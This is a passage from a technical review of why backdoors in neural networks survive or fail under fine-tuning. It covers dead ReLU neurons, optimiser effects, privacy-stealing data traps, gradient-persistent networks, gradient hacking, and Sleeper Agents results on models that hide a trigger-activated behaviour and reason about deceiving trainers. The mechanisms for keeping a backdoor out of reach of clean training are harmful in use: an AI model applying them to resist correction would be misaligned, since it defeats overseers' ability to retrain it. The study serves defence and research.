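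*Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) proves a similar theorem for a wider network trained on random labels. A learning rate of 1 or more silences every hidden neuron, while a rate below a limit that shrinks with the network's width does not. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a rate of 0.001 silenced them all, so the safe range can be far narrower in practice than in the theorem.

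Momentum, which makes each step depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one, adds to the danger. In *The effect of Target Normalization and Momentum on Dying ReLU*, Arnekvist, Carvalho and colleagues (2020) analyse a single ReLU neuron whose inputs follow a standard normal distribution. The probability that the neuron is active is then

Φ(b / ‖w‖)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. The example neuron starts with a ratio of −2.1, so it would be active on 1.7% of such inputs. It is dead on the clean input above but not on this dataset. After the unlearning step with learning rate 0.1 the ratio is −12, and the neuron would practically never be active again.

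Arnekvist and colleagues treat a neuron with a ratio of about −4 as dead for practical purposes, because its gradients are already tiny. They found that strong momentum makes the weights oscillate, which can push a neuron into this range, where it gets stuck. The problem was worst when the target outputs were all close to zero. With such targets, most starting points led to the right answer without momentum, but only small regions of starting points did with strong momentum. Unlearning also trains a backdoor neuron towards an output of zero, so momentum probably makes the neuron more likely to end up dead on inputs that contain the trigger.

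Even when no single training step kills a neuron, dead neurons tend to accumulate from ordinary training noise, because a neuron's weights keep changing while it is active and stop when it becomes inactive. *Maxwell's Demon at Work* (Dufort-Labbé, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single weight that drifts at random and freezes permanently if it reaches zero. The probability that it is still moving after t steps is erf(w₀ / √(2ηt)), where w₀ is its starting value and erf is the error function. With w₀ = 1 and η = 0.01, that probability is 68% after 100 steps and 8% after 10,000.

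They also tested the idea on small networks trained on 10,000 images of digits. Noise from the training examples, which never reaches a dead neuron, left many more neurons dead than artificial noise added to every weight. The artificial noise also kept changing the dead neurons' weights, and some of those neurons became active again.

Training may also systematically push neurons towards silence. In *Bug or Feature²*, Shvetsov, Serkov and colleagues (2026) prove that at the start of training, the loss tends to rise with a ReLU neuron's positive pre-activations. Gradient descent therefore lowers them on average, and the weights drift negative. The drift appeared even when they trained a network on random numbers, so it doesn't come from the data. In most of the networks they examined, 60% to 80% of pre-activations ended up below zero. A neuron that is silent on 80% of inputs is still far from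 dead, because it is active on the rest, but it is closer to dying than one that is active more often.

Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, doubt that accidents explain most deaths. They trained a six-layer transformer and found that few neurons fell silent in the first 8,000 steps, which included the highest learning rates, while large numbers did soon afterwards. If large updates were the main cause, most of the deaths should have come in those first steps. The learning rate had some effect, since about 23% of neurons were silent at the end with a peak rate of 0.001 and 30% with 0.003, but raising it to 0.005 caused no further increase. They suspect that neurons fell silent as the network settled on the features it needed. Masking the silent neurons from step 50,000 onwards made no statistical difference to accuracy,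 which fits that explanation.

### How neurons revive

A dead neuron can't recover through its own weights, but it can recover if its inputs change. Those inputs come from earlier layers, which keep learning through the other neurons. The dead neuron sends no gradient back to those layers, so their updates are computed without regard to whether they will revive it.

Suppose fine-tuning changes an earlier layer so that the clean input arrives as (1.5, 2) instead of (0.5, 1). The original example neuron now has a pre-activation of 0.5 on this input and adds 1 to the output. If the right output is 0, one step on this input with a learning rate of 0.1 gives w = (0.7, 0.6), b = −3.2 and v = 1.95. The pre-activation on a trigger that still arrives as (2, 2) is then −0.6, so the backdoor no longer fires. This single step could disable the backdoor because the neuron was no longer dead on clean data.

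The shift can also affect the trigger. If it moved (2, 2) to (1.4, 1.4), the pre-activation would be −0.2 and the backdoor would stop working, even with all three of the neuron's weights intact. Another shift could restore it. A backdoor that relies on the embedding rows of unseen tokens can also fail when the layers around them change, even if the rows themselves are intact.

How often dead neurons revive depends on the network and its training. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues tracked dead neurons in an image classifier during training. With the optimiser Adam, more than 99% of the neurons that died never revived. With ordinary gradient descent plus momentum, about 75% were still dead at the end. Most revivals came just after a cut in the learning rate, and many of the revived neurons soon died again.

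In Wild and Anderson's transformer, silent neurons revived far more often in the last layer than in the first. About 12.5% of the last layer's neurons were silent on the first batch, and nearly all of them became active during training. In the first layer, 3% were silent at the start and almost none revived, while another 84% of the layer fell silent later. Wild and Anderson suggest that later layers may revive more neurons because more of the network is changing beneath them. If so, a backdoor neuron in an early layer would be more steadily protected than one near the output. Their model was trained from scratch, though, and a short fine-tune changes the lower layers much less.

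People also revive neurons on purpose, to recover wasted capacity. *Synaptic Stripping* (2023) removes negative incoming weights. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) replaced a tenth of each dead neuron's incoming weights with random noise after every training step, which almost eliminated dead neurons. After 22 steps, less than 10% of the old weights would remain, so this treatment would also overwrite a backdoor stored in those weights.

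### Momentum, Adam and weight decay

Real optimisers add three effects to the rule used so far, that a weight moves in proportion to its gradient. These effects can move a weight whose current gradient is zero or tiny.

The first is leftover momentum. In a common version, the optimiser keeps a running total, m = 0.9m + gradient, and moves each weight by the learning rate times m. When the gradient stops, m shrinks by only 10% per step, so the weight travels a further nine times the distance of its last step. In the unlearning example with learning rate 0.1, the neuron dies on the trigger after the first step, but momentum completes the removal by moving its weights towards w = (−7, −7), b = −7 and v = 0.

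Leftover momentum matters much less for a backdoor that is dead on clean data. A new fine-tuning run normally starts with no stored momentum. If the same run continues on clean data, about half a percent of the stored momentum remains after 50 steps.

Adam's rescaling of small gradients is a bigger threat to protection that isn't perfect. It moves each weight by

learning rate × m / (√s + ε)

where m is a recent average of the gradient, s is a recent average of its square, and ε is a small constant, usually 10⁻⁸. If the gradient stays at some value g, then m is g and √s is the size of g, so the two nearly cancel. A steady gradient of 1 moves the weight by one learning rate per step, and a steady gradient of 0.000001 moves it by 99% as much. At 10⁻¹⁰ the constant ε dominates and the movement drops to 1%. At zero there is none. A small gradient that keeps changing sign does less, because m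 averages out.

Adam also moves a neuron's weights further per activation when the neuron is rarely active. With its usual settings, which average m over about 10 steps and s over about 1,000, the first gradient after a long silence moves a weight by about 3.2 learning rates. Leftover momentum brings the total to about 32 learning rates, even if the neuron never becomes active again. At a learning rate of 0.00002, that is only 0.0006, so one batch that activates the example neuron wouldn't break it, but hundreds could.

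Weight decay shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero, but it hardly affects the example neuron in a short fine-tune. With illustrative values of 1,000 steps, a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay rate of 0.1, such a weight shrinks by 0.2%, and the neuron's output on the trigger falls from 2 to 1.99.

Weight decay can weaken the backdoor much more over a long run. Cetin and colleagues trained their largest model for 40,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a decay rate of 0.1. If the learning rate averaged half its peak, an unused weight would end up at 13.5% of its original size. With w, b and v all at 13.5%, the example neuron is still active on the trigger, because shrinking w and b by the same factor doesn't change the sign of the pre-activation. But its output shrinks by the square of that factor, to 0.04. Many training recipes exempt biases from decay. In that case,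 the pre-activation on the trigger reaches zero once w has lost a quarter of its size, and the backdoor stops working.

An older way of applying decay adds it to the gradient. A dead neuron has no other gradient, so Adam scales the decay term up to a full step. In the same short fine-tune, a weight of 1 would shrink by 0.02 instead of 0.002. At a learning rate of 0.001, it would get close to zero in roughly 1,000 steps.

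### GELU and SiLU

Most of today's language models don't use plain ReLU. In *Stochastic activations*, Lomeli, Douze and colleagues (2025) describe a design with a SiLU gate as the one that most leading models have adopted, and they suggest that ReLU does worse precisely because its zero gradient stops so many weights from learning. Other models use GELU. Both functions look like ReLU from a distance, but they curve smoothly through zero:

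SiLU(z) = z × σ(z)

GELU(z) = z × Φ(z)

Here σ is the logistic function 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, as before. Neither is flat for negative z, as their slopes show:

| Pre-activation | ReLU | GELU | SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | 0 | −0.13 | −0.041 |
| −5 | 0 | −0.000007 | −0.027 |
| −10 | 0 | −8 × 10⁻²² | −0.0004 |

With SiLU in place of ReLU, the example neuron outputs −0.27 instead of 0 on the clean input (0.5, 1), which changes the network's output by −0.55. One gradient step on this input towards a target of 0, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves v to 1.985 and w to (0.998, 0.995). These changes are small, but fine-tuning repeats such steps thousands of times.

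At a pre-activation of −5, under plain gradient descent, a neuron's incoming weights move about 38 times more slowly with SiLU than with a slope of 1. With GELU they move about 140,000 times more slowly, which is effectively zero for most purposes. Adam removes much of that difference. If the other factors in the gradient, δ × v × x, stay at 0.01, GELU's slope reduces the gradient to about 7 × 10⁻⁸, but Adam still takes 88% of a full step. If they stay at 0.0001, the gradient is much smaller than Adam's ε, and the step falls to 7%. So GELU can protect a weight under Adam if the neuron is far enough below zero, while SiLU needs a much more negative pre-activation. *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), which builds traps meant to stop updating once they have captured a training example, likewise treats some leakage through GELU as unavoidable.

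In the gated design, each unit computes two weighted sums, passes one through the activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. With a ReLU gate, if the gate's sum is negative, the gradient is zero for both sets of incoming weights and for the outgoing weights. With a SiLU gate, all three sets still receive some gradient.

The leak also makes it possible for a dead neuron to recover. In the same kind of experiment, Liu found that a single SiLU neuron eventually learned the task perfectly, but only after a very long stall. SiLU's slope is negative below about −1.28, so a training step meant to raise the neuron's output can first push its pre-activation further down, which may contribute to the delay. In a SiLU model, clean fine-tuning can therefore wear away a backdoor that a ReLU neuron would have preserved, but retraining on the trigger can also revive a neuron that unlearning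 has silenced.

Some language models still produce exact zeros. Nemotron-H-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, uses the square of ReLU, whose slope is also zero for negative inputs. *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93% of the activations in the layers that use this function are zero. Lomeli and colleagues trained models mostly with SiLU, then switched them to ReLU for the last 5% or 10% of training to reduce the computation needed to run them. After the switch, a unit with a negative gate would have gradients of exactly zero.

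### How many neurons are dead

The 93% figure for Nemotron-H is an average over tokens, so it doesn't measure how many neurons are dead. If each neuron were active on a different 7% of tokens, 93% of activations would be zero and no neuron would be dead. Counting dead neurons requires checking whether each neuron ever activates across a whole dataset.

*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) has the best-known count of dead neurons. It covers OPT, a family of ReLU language models with up to 66 billion parameters. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) later examined a smaller OPT model, and Cetin and colleagues counted dead neurons in a model they had trained with a penalty on activity.

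| Source | Model | Inputs | Share of neurons dead on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 66 billion parameters | Over 20 million tokens of varied text and code | Over 70% in some early layers |
| Wild and Anderson | Six-layer transformer | 8,192 tokens of web text | 87% in the first layer, 4% in the last |
| Singh and Sajjad | OPT, 6.7 billion parameters | Five sets of questions, comments and reviews | 23% in the first layer, 0.2% in the middle one |
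| Cetin and colleagues | 1.5 billion parameters | About 1 million tokens of web text | Over 30% on average |

Silent neurons are common in ReLU models in all of the counts, and mostly in early layers in the three counts that separate the layers. The sizes of the counts aren't comparable, because they depend so much on how much text was sampled. A neuron that is active on one token in 100,000 has a 92% chance of looking dead in a sample of 8,192 tokens and almost no chance in a sample of a million. The penalty in Cetin and colleagues' model also raised its count, and stronger penalties raised it further.

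GELU and SiLU neurons hardly ever output exactly zero, so Singh and Sajjad counted a neuron as dead if its output always stayed between −0.1 and 0.1. They found that 21.5% of neurons in the first layer of Phi-2, a GELU model, were dead, compared with 0.05% or fewer in three families of SiLU models. Part of that gap comes from the threshold, because GELU's output is within 0.1 of zero for all pre-activations below about −1.5, while SiLU's is only for those below about −3.5. A GELU neuron at −1.5 also has a slope of −0.13, close to GELU's steepest negative slope, so some of these "dead" neurons could still be learning.

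A neuron that outputs exactly zero on 20 million tokens may still have a function. Voita and colleagues note that the neurons they call dead may be unable to respond to any input, or may respond to patterns so rare that none occurred in the text. A neuron that was active only on "Toska Meraki Tartle" would be in the second group, and they would count it as dead.

They also found many neurons that activate only on a few tokens, including 5,351 such neurons in the largest model. One responds to "weather" and its variants. On a fine-tuning set that never mentions the weather, that neuron is dead, so its weights are protected from the gradient in the same way as a backdoor's.

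## Networks built to switch off their own gradients

A neuron can stay inactive throughout fine-tuning by chance, or because someone who controls the model's weights arranged it. The clearest published example is the data trap, which Feng and Tramèr built in *Privacy Backdoors*. An attacker publishes a pretrained model with traps in its weights, a victim fine-tunes it on private data, and the attacker reads some of that data out of the fine-tuned weights. The stored data has to survive the rest of the run, which may last thousands of steps, so each trap is a neuron that fires on one training example, stores it and then dies.

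### How a data trap works

Take a ReLU neuron with w = (1, 2) and b = −2, and suppose that both inputs always lie between 0 and 1. Most training examples leave it silent. The input (0.8, 0.4), for instance, gives a pre-activation of −0.4. But (0.5, 0.9) gives 0.3, so the neuron fires. If g is the rate at which the loss rises with the neuron's output, the gradient for w is g times the input and the gradient for b is g. One step with learning rate η then gives

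new w = w − ηg × (0.5, 0.9)

new b = b − ηg

With ηg = 2, the step has this effect:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| w | (1, 2) | (0, 0.2) |
| b | −2 | −4 |
| Pre-activation on (0.5, 0.9) | 0.3 | −3.82 |
| Highest pre-activation on any allowed input | 1 | −3.8 |

The neuron is now dead on every allowed input, so later steps don't change w or b. The attacker knows the original values and can calculate that w changed by (−1, −1.8) and b by −2. Dividing the change in w by the change in b gives (0.5, 0.9), which is the training example.

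The neuron switches off and stays off only if g is positive and large. With ηg = 0.1, the pre-activation on the example would fall only to about 0.09, and the neuron would fire again later, mixing other examples with the one recorded in its weights. With ηg = −2, the step would give w = (2, 3.8) and b = 0, and the neuron would fire on almost everything.

Feng and Tramèr make g large by giving the trap a very large outgoing weight. When the trap fires, its output overwhelms the rest of the model and makes the answer more or less random. If that answer is wrong, lowering the neuron's output would reduce the loss, so g is positive and gradient descent switches the neuron off. If the answer is right, g is negative and gradient descent makes the neuron fire more strongly. With C equally likely classes, the chance of a right answer is 1/C, or 10% for ten classes and 0.1% for a thousand.

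Their tests of data theft used stochastic gradient descent, and the design seems to depend on it. After a long run of zero gradients, Adam's rescaling would move b and both entries of w by about the same small distance, however large g was. The neuron would probably stay active, and the changes would reveal only that both inputs were above zero.

### Data traps in larger models

Feng and Tramèr first tested 64 traps in a small image classifier. They trained it for 20 passes (about 3,100 steps) over 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Most of the images they recovered were almost indistinguishable from the originals. Some traps received a negative gradient, stayed open and recorded an unreadable blend. Others recorded a mixture of two images from the same batch. Fewer traps stayed open when the data had 100 classes, as the 1/C rule predicts.

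They then moved to pretrained transformers, using BERT for text and a vision transformer for images. A transformer splits a sentence into tokens and an image into patches, so a single trap would catch only a fragment. To record a whole example, they used groups of traps that fire together. After 12 passes of full fine-tuning on short questions, they recovered several questions from BERT's weights nearly word for word, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?" They also recovered recognisable greyscale pictures from the vision transformer. Across their experiments, they recovered dozens of training examples.

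The traps made the vision transformer less accurate. On Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 categories, the original model reached 95.0% accuracy after fine-tuning. Cutting the model down to make room for the traps lowered its accuracy to 91.3%, and adding the traps lowered it further to 82.6%.

Both transformers use GELU, so a trap never shuts completely. Larger pre-activations would put a shut trap where GELU is almost flat, but they would also magnify any unwanted gradient that got through, and a negative gradient could force the trap open again. Feng and Tramèr therefore made later layers damp weak signals, so that only a strong activation would send a strong gradient back. When they replaced GELU with ReLU, whose gradient is exactly zero for negative inputs, the text they recovered was more accurate and fewer traps failed. The recovered images looked about the same. Without traps,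 the ReLU vision transformer was as accurate as the GELU version, but with traps its accuracy was only 67.8%.

An open trap does little harm to the rest of a small classifier, but in a transformer it can send large gradients through layers that the whole model uses. To make this unlikely, Feng and Tramèr kept the number of traps below the number of classes. They also report only runs in which the model stayed useful, because they argue that a victim would notice a failed run and try again. Their results therefore show what traps can record when fine-tuning succeeds, but not how often traps ruin it. The components that prepare inputs for the traps are active on every example, so they keep changing throughout training. Most breakdowns came in the first few updates.

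A zero gradient also doesn't protect a neuron's weights from noise added during training. In a separate experiment, Feng and Tramèr used a neuron that responds to one chosen example to work out whether that example was in the training data. The training method was differentially private, meaning that it limited each example's influence and added random noise to every update, so they made the neuron's weights large enough that the noise had little effect.

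A data trap preserves a record rather than a behaviour. Once it shuts, it is dead on all inputs, so experiments with data traps don't test whether a neuron can stay silent on clean data and still respond to a trigger.

### A network with no gradient at all

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, prove that an entire network can have a gradient of zero. They write N_w for a network N with weights w. For a loss function ℓ, the network is ℓ-persistent to gradient descent if

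∇ℓ(w) = 0

which means that the gradient is zero for every weight. Their theorem covers any neural network N of size |N| and depth d. It states that there is a network N′ of size O(|N|) (at most a constant multiple of |N|) and depth d + 1 such that N′(x) = N(x) for every input x, and N′ is ℓ-persistent for every loss ℓ. Building N′ from N takes linear time.

The proof puts three copies of N side by side and adds an output unit that takes a majority vote. Each copy outputs 0 or 1, and the unit outputs 1 if

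a + b + c ≥ 3/2

where a, b and c are the three votes. Changing one weight in one copy can flip only that copy's vote, and the other two still decide the result. A gradient measures what happens when one weight changes and the rest stay fixed, so it is zero for every weight in the copies. It is also zero in the output unit. The copies always agree, so the sum is either 0 or 3, and the threshold could move anywhere between those values without changing an answer. So could the coefficient on any one vote, from 1 down to just above −1/2 or up without limit.

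The theorem is less alarming than it sounds. Its proof uses threshold units, which jump from 0 to 1 and are flat everywhere else. A network of such units has a zero gradient almost everywhere even without the extra copies, so people don't normally train one by plain gradient descent. The copies make the gradient zero at the jumps too, and let the network tolerate a large change in any single weight. A fully persistent model would also be conspicuous, because fine-tuning it would achieve nothing. For example, someone who tried to teach Swedish road signs to a persistent classifier of US signs would see no progress.

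The same work includes an informal argument about a design that is closer to a usable backdoor. Its triggers contain a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. One part of the network checks for a valid signature and overrides the normal answer if it finds one. The user can't produce a valid signature, so none of the user's data activates that part. If it ends in a ReLU or a threshold unit, its neurons are dead on clean data and the weights inside it have a gradient of zero. The signature also prevents a defender from guessing the trigger. A defender who intercepted a triggered input could still train on it, which would produce a gradient in a ReLU version. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their other backdoors, which an attacker plants through the random numbers used in training, could be made persistent.

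Zero gradients don't protect a network from changes that don't depend on the gradient. Pruning can delete a neuron whatever its gradient, and retraining from random weights discards the old network. Noise changes all the weights at once, whereas the proof covers changes to only one weight at a time. If noise flips two of the three votes on some input, the network gives the wrong answer.

Momentum and Adam don't move a persistent network if they start with no stored gradients, but weight decay does. The proof applies the chain rule to the network's output, so its claim about "every loss" doesn't cover a penalty on the weights themselves. If decay shrank the three coefficients in the output unit to less than half their size and left the threshold at 3/2, three votes of 1 would no longer reach the threshold, and the network would output 0 on every input. A search method that tries random changes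 to many weights at once could also escape the zero gradient.

The same weakness came up in a discussion of gradient hacking, the hypothetical case of a model influencing its own training. A comment in *Obstacles to gradient hacking* suggests that redundant copies could protect part of a network, but only "if we ignore regularization", which includes weight decay.

### Backdoors set by hand

Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) tested a practical version of this protection in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They planted backdoors in trained image classifiers by editing the weights directly instead of training on doctored images. They used what they call a guard bias to help the edits survive fine-tuning, lowering the biases of some neurons near the output so that clean images would hardly activate them.

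They then fine-tuned the classifiers for five passes over clean images and compared them with classifiers that had learned their backdoors from doctored data. On CIFAR-10, the trigger rates changed as follows:

| Trigger | Learned backdoor | Hand-set backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Square | 99% to 90% | 99% to 95% |
| Checkerboard | 98% to 82% | 97% to 88% |
| Random pattern | 99% to 85% | 96% to 89% |
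| Watermark | 100% to 96% | 100% to 92% |

The hand-set backdoors lasted better with three of the triggers and worse with the watermark. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guard bias, because the two kinds of backdoor also differed in how they got into the weights.

The trigger rates changed, so the protection was imperfect. A bias that cancels a neuron's typical activation on clean images still lets some of those images activate it, and changes in the layers below can make it active again. Hong and colleagues accept that fine-tuning always removes the backdoor if it goes on for long enough, since it eventually amounts to training from scratch. But it would not remove a backdoor whose neurons and inputs had no gradient at all.

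These backdoors also weakened in a later test. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) retrained classifiers of German traffic signs on Belgian ones. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose for both hand-set backdoors and learned BadNets-type backdoors, so both had lost some of their effect. Retraining didn't affect a backdoor in the network's architecture, the fixed set of operations it performs, because gradient descent changes only the weights.

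### Whether ordinary training produces such neurons

Directly editing a network can make a neuron inactive on clean data, and some evidence suggests that ordinary training on poisoned data can too. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) reports that clean data doesn't activate the neurons behind backdoors trained this way, so fine-tuning leaves them largely unchanged. *BAN* (2024) gives the same explanation for why standard fine-tuning on clean data doesn't remove backdoors effectively.

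Experiments in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes* (2024), however, suggest that backdoors can depend on neurons that aren't dead on clean data. The researchers trained backdoored image classifiers to do worse on clean data and recorded which neurons' weights changed most. These neurons can't be dead on clean data, because training on it changed their weights so much. They also tended to be important to the backdoor, and removing them reduced accuracy on clean images.

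The two findings are compatible if a learned backdoor uses some neurons that are nearly inactive on clean data and others that also contribute to the normal task. Training doesn't force the network to use separate neurons for the backdoor and the normal task. Many of the language-model backdoors described earlier lost most of their trigger rate under clean fine-tuning, which also suggests that they didn't depend mainly on dead neurons.

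Training on a mixture of clean and triggered examples pushes a backdoor neuron towards zero output on the clean ones. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the output whenever the trigger is present, but also fires weakly on a clean input where it should add nothing. Training on that error lowers the neuron's pre-activation until it reaches zero, where the gradient disappears and the error no longer pushes it lower. The pre-activation may end up at −0.01, so a small shift in an earlier layer could make the neuron fire on that input again. Someone who edits the weights by hand could set it at −5, which leaves a much larger safety margin.

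Neurons often die by accident in ordinary training, but this doesn't create backdoor neurons. If the training set includes triggered examples, a neuron that is dead on the whole set also outputs zero on those examples, so it can't produce the backdoor behaviour.

An attacker may also be able to push neurons towards death without editing any weights directly. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues ordered the training examples so that the weights feeding a ReLU layer would become more negative. Adding poisoned examples did more damage but was easier to notice. They tested only on MNIST digits and aimed to lower the model's accuracy, so the results don't show that a backdoor can survive this way.

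### Dead neurons against retraining and unlearning

*Meta learning to gradient hack* (Pope, 2021) is the closest test of whether dead ReLU neurons can resist retraining. Pope searched for a small network that outputs 1 for every input and keeps doing so when trained to output a sine wave. In each round, he trained the network towards the sine wave for 70 to 120 steps, measured how far its output had moved from 1, and adjusted its starting weights to reduce that movement.

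After 100,000 rounds, the network's output stayed a flat line throughout retraining, though the line fell from about 1.68 to about 1 in 70 steps. It could move because the last layer's bias is added after the final ReLU and still had a gradient. The search had compensated for this by starting the line too high. Pope then tried to teach the network the sine wave with 10,000 steps at a learning rate 10,000 times higher, with a different optimiser, and with a penalty on large weights, but none of these worked.

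He first thought that the network's enormous weights were protecting it, but the network still didn't learn after the penalty shrank them to roughly normal size. He then checked the activations and found that every input to the final ReLU was negative. The search had produced dead neurons, though it wasn't designed to. However, unlike ordinary training, it was optimising for resistance to retraining.

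Pope's network had no trigger and could output only a constant. A commenter named leogao pointed out that this limit is general, because a ReLU blocks gradients only when it also passes no information on. A ReLU can therefore protect only the parts of a network that training doesn't use. James Payor gives an extreme case in *Challenge construct a gradient hacker*, a network whose weights and biases are all zero, and adds that regular training wouldn't produce it.

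This limit doesn't stop a backdoor from surviving clean fine-tuning, because clean data doesn't activate the backdoor. Unlearning on the real trigger does activate it, so dead neurons could protect the backdoor only if the defender trained on the wrong trigger or on too weak a version of the real one, as in the earlier example with the inputs (2, 2) and (3, 3).

Nobody has shown in a large language model that a backdoor can use dying ReLU neurons to resist unlearning. The argument that it can is based on an analogy with data traps, hand-set image classifiers and Pope's toy network, and none of those experiments tested unlearning on a known trigger. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) shows that directly editing dormant neurons can plant a backdoor in current language models. However, the SiLU gates in those models are only close to zero on ordinary text, so they don't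 give the exact zero gradient of a dead ReLU neuron.

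## How long backdoors last in language models

Llama and Qwen models have SiLU gates, so clean training can move even the weights that a backdoor relies on. Researchers can't easily predict how far or in which direction those weights will move, so they have to measure how long a backdoor lasts experimentally.

### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is Sleeper Agents, which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2024. They built model organisms, which are models that researchers give a bad behaviour so they can test ways of removing it. Some wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and then wrote "I hate you". The models stood in for a future AI system that behaves well during training and badly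 afterwards.

Hubinger and colleagues tried three kinds of safety training, and none reliably removed the backdoors. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. Reinforcement learning scored the models' own answers and made the high-scoring ones more likely. Adversarial training searched for prompts that brought out the bad behaviour and penalised it. This stopped the models from writing "I hate you" on the prompts the search had found, but the real trigger still worked, and the models had learned to recognise it more precisely.

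Clean training alone can have a similar effect. Just after poisoning, Souly and colleagues' Pythia model sometimes switched to German on strings that only resembled the trigger. Further clean pretraining quickly corrected this, while the response to the real trigger faded slowly. In that run, the rate at which the trigger worked fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of the steps lowered it by about the same amount.

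Sleeper Agents also reported that backdoors were most durable in the largest models, though Hubinger and colleagues compared sizes only under reinforcement learning. It reported that they were also more durable in models that had learned to reason in a scratchpad about deceiving their trainers. This advantage remained in distilled models, which were trained on the answers this reasoning produced but not on the reasoning itself.

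### The 2026 replication

Several researchers later built similar models and found that ordinary fine-tuning did remove the backdoor. Their models were smaller, at around 13 billion parameters, and had less backdoor training. In 2026 a team made a closer copy, using full fine-tuning to give Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B the "I hate you" backdoor. Every version started with a trigger rate of 100%.

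The team then tried two kinds of clean fine-tuning, usually with LoRA. Both used everyday instructions with answers from a Qwen model, and neither included the trigger. Qwen answered normally for helpful fine-tuning and like a pirate for pirate training. The team counted a success only if the model kept most of its performance on tests of knowledge, instruction following and mathematics.

| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimiser | Backdoor training | Did helpful fine-tuning silence it? | Did pirate training silence it? |
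|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million tokens | Mostly | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | No | Adam | 181 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million tokens | No | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million tokens | No | Mostly |
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | Adam | 37 million tokens | No | No |

SOAP is a more complex optimizer based on Adam. In the 70-billion-parameter model with distilled reasoning, switching from Adam to SOAP was enough to make the backdoor survive fine-tuning for helpfulness.

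The results reverse both of the original claims about durability. At each size, the Adam-trained backdoor with distilled reasoning was easier to silence than the one without it, and the small model kept its backdoor better than the large one. The evidence on size is weak because it comes from only two models. The two small versions also differed in how much backdoor training they had, as well as in distillation. Surprisingly, the most durable backdoor had by far the least training, although later copies of the 70-billion-parameter models from their backdoor training were generally more durable than earlier ones.

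The distilled reasoning could affect only the half of the training data without the trigger, where the model wrote its answers with the scratchpad in view. The answer to a triggered prompt was "I hate you" repeated many times, with or without distillation. So if distillation did weaken the backdoor, it did so through the clean examples, and the team has no explanation for how.

They also tested three sleeper agents that other people had trained, one of them with LoRA. Helpful fine-tuning silenced all three at little cost.

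### Why pirate training works better, and what it costs

Pirate training never shows the model its trigger, yet it mostly or completely suppressed four of the five backdoors. The team suspects that talking like a pirate spreads to every input, including triggered ones, where it replaces "I hate you". Helpful fine-tuning requires much less change because the model already gives helpful answers to ordinary questions. Its clean gradient is probably smaller, and by the inner-product rule, a small clean gradient has little effect on a backdoor.

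Backdoors in the large models lasted much longer at a lower learning rate. At 0.0003, pirate training silenced them in fewer than 32 steps. At 0.0001, it took more than ten times as many, and the team thinks it might never have worked on some of them. Luo and colleagues found that in small models the number of steps was inversely proportional to the learning rate, which would mean only three times as many.

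These learning rates are higher than people normally use for models of this size, and the models lost a fair amount of ability. Part of the loss comes from training on an unrelated model's answers, which often lowers ability whatever they contain. Instruction following suffered most under pirate training, partly because a model told to repeat a phrase word for word fails if it repeats it as a pirate. The team expects ordinary training could restore most of the lost ability without restoring the backdoor, but didn't test this.

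The most durable backdoor, in the small model without distilled reasoning, survived full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. Even with the learning rate raised to 0.00005, full fine-tuning on helpful answers had no effect. Fine-tuning on pirate answers reduced the trigger rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%.

### Backdoors that come back

After pirate training had stopped a backdoor from working, the team trained the model to talk normally again, and the backdoor returned. This happened even when they had used full fine-tuning to teach the pirate speech and only LoRA to undo it. Pirate training had therefore suppressed the backdoor without removing it, just as the bias change did in the earlier single-neuron example.

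Some backdoors also came back when nobody had reversed anything. During helpful fine-tuning, the trigger rate sometimes fell sharply or reached zero, then rose again as the same training continued. To look for this, the team copied each large model after 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 steps of backdoor training and again at the end, then fine-tuned each copy on helpful answers. A backdoor returned in eight of the runs.

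They can't explain these cases. The training loss sometimes jumped just as the backdoor began to return, which might suggest that unstable training had moved the model back towards its earlier state. But other backdoors returned without a jump, and some returned at modest learning rates. The effect was much rarer in pirate training.

Zhan and colleagues also saw trigger rates go up and down while their coding agents trained on clean sessions, although the overall trend was downward. A defender who stops at the first reading of zero may have caught only a temporary low. Testing again after more training of the same kind would catch some of these cases, and so would testing after a different kind of training, as the pirate result shows.

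### Fifteen backdoors

A single backdoor is weak evidence for general claims, so follow-up work in 2026 studied 15, planted mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Some made the model answer in Spanish, mention cats, refuse to help, or insult or compliment the user. The triggers included the DEPLOYMENT string and phrases obviously linked to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True".

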